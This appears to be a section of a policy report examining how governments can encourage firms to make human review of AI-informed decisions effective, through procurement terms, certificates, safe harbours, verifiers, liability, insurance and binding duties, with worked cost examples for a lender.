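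A firm can build its own switch without waiting for regulators, but planning for its use is harder. The firm has to decide in advance what will trigger a stop, who can order one outside office hours, what happens to half-finished work, and how to serve the customers who keep arriving. If the bank has 20 trained employees to take over from its agents, and each case takes one employee a minute, they can handle 9,600 of the 100,000 daily disputes. The bank should decide beforehand whose cases they take first, such as those of customers who can't pay their rent until the money comes back.

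## How governments can encourage adoption

A company will usually adopt human review voluntarily only if it expects to gain more than it spends. Suppose a lender's model flags 5,000 decisions a year as doubtful, and an officer who costs $60 an hour takes ten minutes to review each one. The reviews cost $50,000 a year. If they save the lender $30,000 in expected losses, such as bad loans and legal claims, the lender is $20,000 worse off. It would need more than $20,000 in other benefits to review the decisions voluntarily.

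The reviews may still be worth doing. If the officer corrects 100 wrongful refusals a year, and each would have cost the applicant $1,000 in more expensive credit or a lost deposit, applicants gain $100,000. The lender loses $20,000, so together they are $80,000 better off, but the lender receives none of the applicants' gain. This is the main economic reason for a government to step in.

A government could close the gap by offering the lender a benefit worth $25,000 a year, such as a contract, a legal protection or a certificate that attracts customers. The conditions matter as much as the amount, because the lender could instead tell its officer to spend one minute on each file, which would cost $5,000 and might save only $3,000 in losses.

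| | Ten-minute reviews | One-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cost | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Losses prevented | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| Result with no reward | −$20,000 | −$2,000 |
| Result if any review earns $25,000 | +$5,000 | +$23,000 |
| Result if only reviews that pass a test earn $25,000 | +$5,000 | −$2,000 |

If any review earns the reward, the lender makes the most money by reviewing badly. A test that careless officers fail removes this temptation, but reviewing 550 extra files with known answers, as in the earlier example of planted errors, would take about 92 hours and cost $5,500. That would leave the lender $500 worse off, so the government would have to pay for part of the test or offer a slightly larger reward.

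### Terms for selling AI to governments

Recommendation 17 included government purchasing rules among its incentives, and Australia has since written some. On 17 March 2025 the Commonwealth published model clauses for agencies that buy AI, according to AGS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025), a legal update from the government's lawyers. For custom-built systems, the clauses require the seller to design the AI so that people can effectively oversee it, and testing and monitoring must cover bias and drift.

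The Digital Transformation Agency's later *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, for AI that runs as a cloud service, is more specific. It requires the system to log its decisions automatically and to have a "circuit-breaker" that lets the buying agency stop it immediately. An optional clause requires the seller to give the agency's staff enough guidance to interpret an output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it. That clause closely follows the wording of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which was consulted when the earlier clauses were drafted.

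These terms mostly reward suppliers for building oversight features, so an agency could buy a system with a well-designed override button that staff never use. But the template also has places for acceptance tests, service levels and price credits for poor service. An agency could use these to require, for example, that trained staff using the system catch at least 60% of planted errors. The supplier would then lose money if its screens hid information that staff needed.

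The template is guidance, so agencies can leave clauses out. Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, still expect other customers to adopt at least some of the clauses. Such adoption is the most likely way for the clauses to help a private lender's applicants, because a supplier that has already built logs and an override function for a government agency can sell them to a bank at little extra cost.

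American agencies follow two memos from April 2025, one on using AI and one on buying it. According to the National Law Review, the first requires human oversight for "high-impact" uses and a remedy or appeal for people affected by AI-enabled decisions, and agencies must stop or pause systems that don't comply. The second, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies to work out early whether a system is likely to have high-impact uses, and to test products in conditions close to those of actual use.

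A use is high-impact if the AI's output is the "primary basis" for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's access to credit, housing or employment. An agency could therefore argue that its staff give other evidence more weight, as a New York employer could under Local Law 144.

The buying memo also excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally. If a construction company ranks its own job applicants with AI while building a federal courthouse, the memo doesn't cover the ranking. Agencies must consider whether to make bidders disclose incidental uses, but only where the AI is part of performing the contract.

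In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, proposed stronger terms in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Contractors would have had to provide a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability", including a summary of the steps between an AI system's input and its output. The government could also have run its own automated tests on the system at any time and suspended it until the contractor fixed any problems. Few other incentives depend so directly on measured performance, although the tests would have measured the AI and not the people who check it.

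Industry objected, and GSA published a narrower draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new version applies only when a large language model processes government data. It exempts models embedded in common commercial products or incidental to what the government is buying. It would not cover a conventional model that scores loan or job applicants. GSA took comments until 3 August, according to the Federal Register (2026).

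A government could go further and set conditions on how its contractors treat their own applicants and staff. In the United States, a 1965 executive order required federal contractors to take active steps against discrimination in employment, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) found that the Black share of a workplace's employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the five years after the workplace became a contractor. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the workplace stopped being one. Purchasing conditions can therefore change who gets hired, and the change seems to last at some employers after the conditions no longer apply. But these conditions give a government no leverage over companies that never sell to it.

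### Certificates and test reports

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI, including policies, responsibilities, risk assessment, monitoring and internal audits. A firm that wants a certificate pays an outside body to audit it, usually with a shorter check every year and a full one every three years. Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. Both supply AI to other companies, which have good reason to ask for evidence of an outside inspection.

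The certificate shows that a firm has a system for managing AI, but not that its reviewers catch mistakes. An auditor might confirm that the lender has a procedure for loan officers, trains them and examines its override rate every quarter. The lender could pass even if its officers made decisions worse, as long as it had a process for finding and dealing with problems. A firm can also certify only part of its business, so a customer should check that the certificate covers the product it is buying.

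Australia's contract template includes an optional clause that requires the seller to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 and supply evidence within ten business days. This makes certification more valuable to suppliers, but it could also favour large ones, because a $40,000 audit is a serious expense for a company with $1 million in sales but trivial for one with $1 billion.

Singapore's AI Verify is closer to a performance test. The government released it as a pilot in 2022 and made the software freely available in June 2023. By then, more than 50 companies had shown interest. A firm runs the software on its own computers to measure a model's fairness, its robustness (how well it copes with unusual inputs) and how far its outputs can be explained. The firm then decides whether to share the resulting report. The lender could use the software to find out whether its model wrongly refuses women more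 often than men.

Human oversight is one of AI Verify's 11 principles, but firms assess it themselves by answering questions and gathering documents. The software therefore tests the model but leaves the reviewers' performance largely unchecked. AI Verify also has no pass mark, so a firm can truthfully say it has used it even if the results were very poor.

A follow-up pilot in 2025 matched specialist testers with 17 organisations that used generative AI. It is harder to mislead outside testers than to give misleading answers to a questionnaire, but the pilot was very small, and organisations that volunteer for testing are probably among the more careful.

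### Legal protection for following a framework

A *safe harbour* protects a firm from some liability if it follows a stated practice. Ohio created one for cybersecurity in 2018. A company sued for poor security after a data breach has a defence if it maintained and followed a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. The company pays for the programme, and nobody has to check it unless there is a lawsuit. There seems to be little good evidence on whether Ohio's companies suffer fewer breaches as a result.

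Colorado's 2024 AI act, since repealed, borrowed the idea. A firm would have had a defence if it both discovered and corrected a violation through feedback, testing or internal review, and complied with a recognised framework. The act named ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, is drafted much less clearly. It bars a court from finding a firm liable if the firm "discovers a violation" in one of several ways, such as through testing or feedback. The last item on the list is a garbled clause that combines "an internal review process" and substantial compliance with a NIST document.

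Compliance with the framework is listed under the words about discovering a violation, so the better reading is that a company must both follow the framework and discover the violation through internal review to qualify for the safe harbour. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) instead treats compliance as a separate safe harbour, but a company with only a NIST-style policy would be taking a risk if it relied on that more generous reading.

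The NIST document that Texas names is a supplement on generative AI, so it has little relevance to conventional credit scores. A lender could instead use another recognised framework, and NIST's main one would presumably qualify. Organisations following that framework are expected to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, but it sets no standard for how many errors a reviewer should catch.

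The protection isn't worth much anyway, because the Texas act requires so little. Its discrimination rule prohibits only developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and worse results for one group don't by themselves prove intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and firms get 60 days to correct a violation. A federally insured bank automatically complies with the discrimination rule if it follows banking law.

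The maximum penalty for a violation that a firm can't correct is $200,000. If a firm thought it had a 1% chance of paying that in any year, complete protection would be worth $2,000 a year, a tenth of the $20,000 gap in the opening example. The safe harbour also covers only actions by the attorney general under this act, so a rejected applicant could still sue under other discrimination laws.

Governments could encourage companies to measure how well human review works, instead of just writing a policy about it, by letting them keep the test results out of lawsuits. American lending law has offered a similar protection since the 1990s. A lender that voluntarily tests itself for discrimination can generally keep the results out of a lawsuit if it corrects any likely violation it finds. The protection covers only tests that produce new information, such as sending people to a branch to pose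 as applicants. Planting test files among the loans that staff review might also qualify if the purpose was to check for discrimination. A government could extend this protection to tests for reviewers' ordinary mistakes.

### California's independent verifiers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up outside checks on AI, on 9 September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

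The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to develop the application process, the criteria for choosing verifiers and a procedure for removing bad ones. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. No company has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to use AI in California.

A company that has been audited may benefit if someone later sues it over harm from its AI. Having had an audit under a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. On a literal reading, the law gives weight to having an audit, not to passing it. A sensible court would want to see the results, and bad ones could help the person suing, so a firm that expects bad results may prefer not to be audited.

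McNerney's bill originally offered far more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which preserves the earlier versions, shows that the bill would have presumed a developer had taken reasonable care if its AI was certified when it injured someone, unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have made certifiers' mistakes very costly for victims, who had no part in choosing the certifier. California was probably right to drop the presumption, since no one yet knew how good the certifiers would be.

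Verifiers may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. They must also be free of the company's control. These rules prevent the most obvious conflict of interest, but the company still chooses its verifier, so one known for being strict may lose customers to a lenient one.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. California could test the same arrangement by collecting fees centrally and assigning verifiers at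 random.

The public will also learn little about how strict each verifier is. Verifiers have to report every year on their methods, funding and governance, but the statute doesn't require them to publish how many systems they examined or how many had serious problems.

### Lawsuits and insurance

Liability can encourage firms to review AI-informed decisions without any special scheme, because a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, Derek Mobley says more than 100 employers rejected him after he applied through Workday's hiring software. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability, which Workday denies.

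Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated part of the job of rejecting candidates to its software. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling found that the software discriminates.

The agency ruling matters because it gives the developer, which sees far more applicants than any single employer, a direct reason to test its tool. Workday said its tools had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period covered by the age claim. Discrimination law also covers who was hired or rejected, so a company can't defend a biased result just by showing that a person was involved in the decision.

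But lawsuits don't deal with most mistakes. If a model wrongly rejects an applicant for a reason unrelated to any protected characteristic, the applicant usually has no discrimination claim. Other applicants never learn that software scored them. Companies may also avoid measuring their errors because they fear a court will order them to hand over the results, which is another reason to protect honest testing.

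Insurers could reflect these distant risks in a yearly premium. Suppose a lender's review process reduces its chance of a $2 million legal claim from 2% a year to 1%. The expected saving is $20,000 a year, just short of what the lender in the opening example needs. An insurer that could verify the reduction might lower the premium by up to that amount.

Some insurers are instead moving to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which drafts wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI. An exclusion makes a firm bear its own losses, which gives it a reason to be careful. But if the firm can't afford to pay a large claim, the people it harmed may get nothing.

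Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has offered policies that pay out if a model performs worse than promised. The insurer has to measure the model's performance to price such a policy, so this is one of the few incentives that depend on results. However, it measures only what could lead to a claim. An applicant who is wrongly refused a loan and never complains costs the insurer nothing, so it has no reason to reward a lender for treating such applicants better.

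| Incentive | Who pays | Who checks | Which firms it reaches | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | The supplier at first, then taxpayers through the price | The agency buying the AI | Suppliers to government | Mostly oversight features, sometimes test results |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The firm | An outside auditor | Volunteers | A management process |
| AI Verify | The firm | The firm, or a tester it hires | Volunteers | Measured results for the model, documents for oversight |
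| Texas's safe harbour | The firm | The attorney general or a court, after a problem | Firms covered by the act | Finding a violation, possibly with a framework in place |
| California's SB 813 | The audited firm | A verifier that the state has approved | Volunteers | Having had an audit, though a court may look at the result |
| Discrimination lawsuits | The firm that loses or settles | A court | Firms that people can identify and sue | Fair outcomes |
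| Insurance | The firm, through its premium | The insurer | Firms that buy cover | Fewer expected claims |

### What Cyber Essentials achieved

Britain launched Cyber Essentials, a voluntary cybersecurity certificate, in 2014. It covers five areas of basic technical protection. At the lower level, a firm assesses itself and an outside body verifies its answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, independent testers also examine a sample of the firm's systems, according to an impact evaluation from DSIT, the UK's technology department. Certificates last a year, and the government requires them for some of its contracts.

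In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the minister for cybersecurity, Feryal Clark, said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. She added that organisations requiring their suppliers to be certified had fewer incidents involving suppliers. The second finding is encouraging for purchasing rules, because the buyer's requirement reached companies that might not otherwise have applied.

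The 92% figure doesn't show how much of the difference the certificate caused, because careful firms are more likely to apply for one. Suppose the certificate did nothing and only careful firms applied. If careful firms made 8 claims a year per 10,000 firms, careless ones made 123, and a fifth of uncertified firms were careful, then uncertified firms would average 100 claims and certified firms would still make 92% fewer. The certificate very probably does some good, since its controls block common attacks, but the true effect could be well below 92%.

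Uptake has been low. By the end of February 2024, just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate, fewer than 1% of the more than five million that could have applied, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Roughly three-quarters of British businesses have no employees, but even if those were excluded, the share would be only about 2%.

A similar certificate would probably be less effective for human review than for cybersecurity. A company that suffers a cyberattack may lose its own data and several days of sales, so it has a strong interest in good protection. But when a lender's model wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant suffers most of the harm. Insurers also learn about many successful attacks from claims, while most wrongful refusals produce no claim.

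Security controls are also easier to check than human review. A tester can see whether a laptop has the latest updates, but to find out whether reviewers notice mistakes, the tester has to watch them decide real or planted cases. Self-assessment would be especially weak for human review, because firms can honestly misjudge how involved their staff are in decisions, as most employers in the ICO's study did.

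The higher level of Cyber Essentials is therefore the better one to copy. Every year, an independent tester could plant errors in a firm's files and count how many the firm's reviewers caught. Annual renewal would also suit AI, because models drift and reviewers leave.

Governments should also plan early how to evaluate a new scheme. The UK government commissioned DSIT's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* in December 2022, more than eight years after the scheme's launch, along with a study of whether it could measure the scheme's impact. For an AI certificate, a government could offer free tests to a random half of the firms that applied, then compare the two groups' error rates a year later. Random selection would separate the scheme's effect from differences in how careful the firms already were.

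### Voluntary measures or binding duties

The Australian Human Rights Commission preferred to start with guidance and incentives, partly because AI-informed decisions vary widely. Experiments on human review give this view some support. A review process that improves decisions made with a poor model can worsen those made with a good one, so a law requiring a person to check every output would sometimes do harm. A voluntary scheme lets firms try different arrangements, and a bad one affects only the firms that chose it.

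Supporters of voluntary measures can also point out that binding duties often produce token compliance. Many American states already required a doctor to review medical denials when Cigna's doctors were reportedly spending 1.2 seconds on each. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits, but researchers found few of them.

One argument for binding duties is that some firms won't volunteer. A lender that loses $20,000 a year by reviewing decisions properly has little reason to join a voluntary scheme, and one with a very inaccurate model has the most to hide. The people affected usually can't avoid these firms by choosing a better one. A job applicant rarely knows which employers use software to assess applicants, and a driver can't easily switch to a platform with fairer reviewers.

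There is also good evidence that binding rules work when governments enforce them. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared workplaces in California that the state had randomly chosen for inspection with similar workplaces that it hadn't inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the uninspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Inspectors of AI-informed decisions would have a harder job, because a careless reviewer is harder to spot than a missing guard on a saw.

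The size of a penalty matters less if firms don't expect an inspection. Suppose a regulator inspects 1% of lenders each year and always notices missing reviews. A fine has to exceed $2 million to outweigh the $20,000 a lender saves each year by skipping reviews. If the regulator inspects 20% of lenders, a fine of just over $100,000 is enough. Delay can also weaken a penalty. Uber's fine was far larger than either of these, but it came about six years after the complaint, and a fine that late may not deter a manager who expects to have left by then.

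On balance, the evidence favours binding duties for decisions that can leave someone without a job, a home, medical care or a large loan, supplemented by voluntary incentives. The duties should cover what most firms won't do out of self-interest: telling people that AI was involved, offering a real review on request, keeping records and measuring how often their decisions are wrong. The law can let firms decide whether a person checks every case before a decision is made, because the right choice depends on the model and the reviewers.

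Governments should require firms that claim human review as a safeguard to test it. In the opening example, testing would cost the lender about $5,500 a year, roughly a ninth of the $50,000 it spends on reviews, and would show whether those reviews do any good. Governments could then reserve contracts and legal protection for firms whose reviewers pass, so that one-minute reviews would no longer be profitable.
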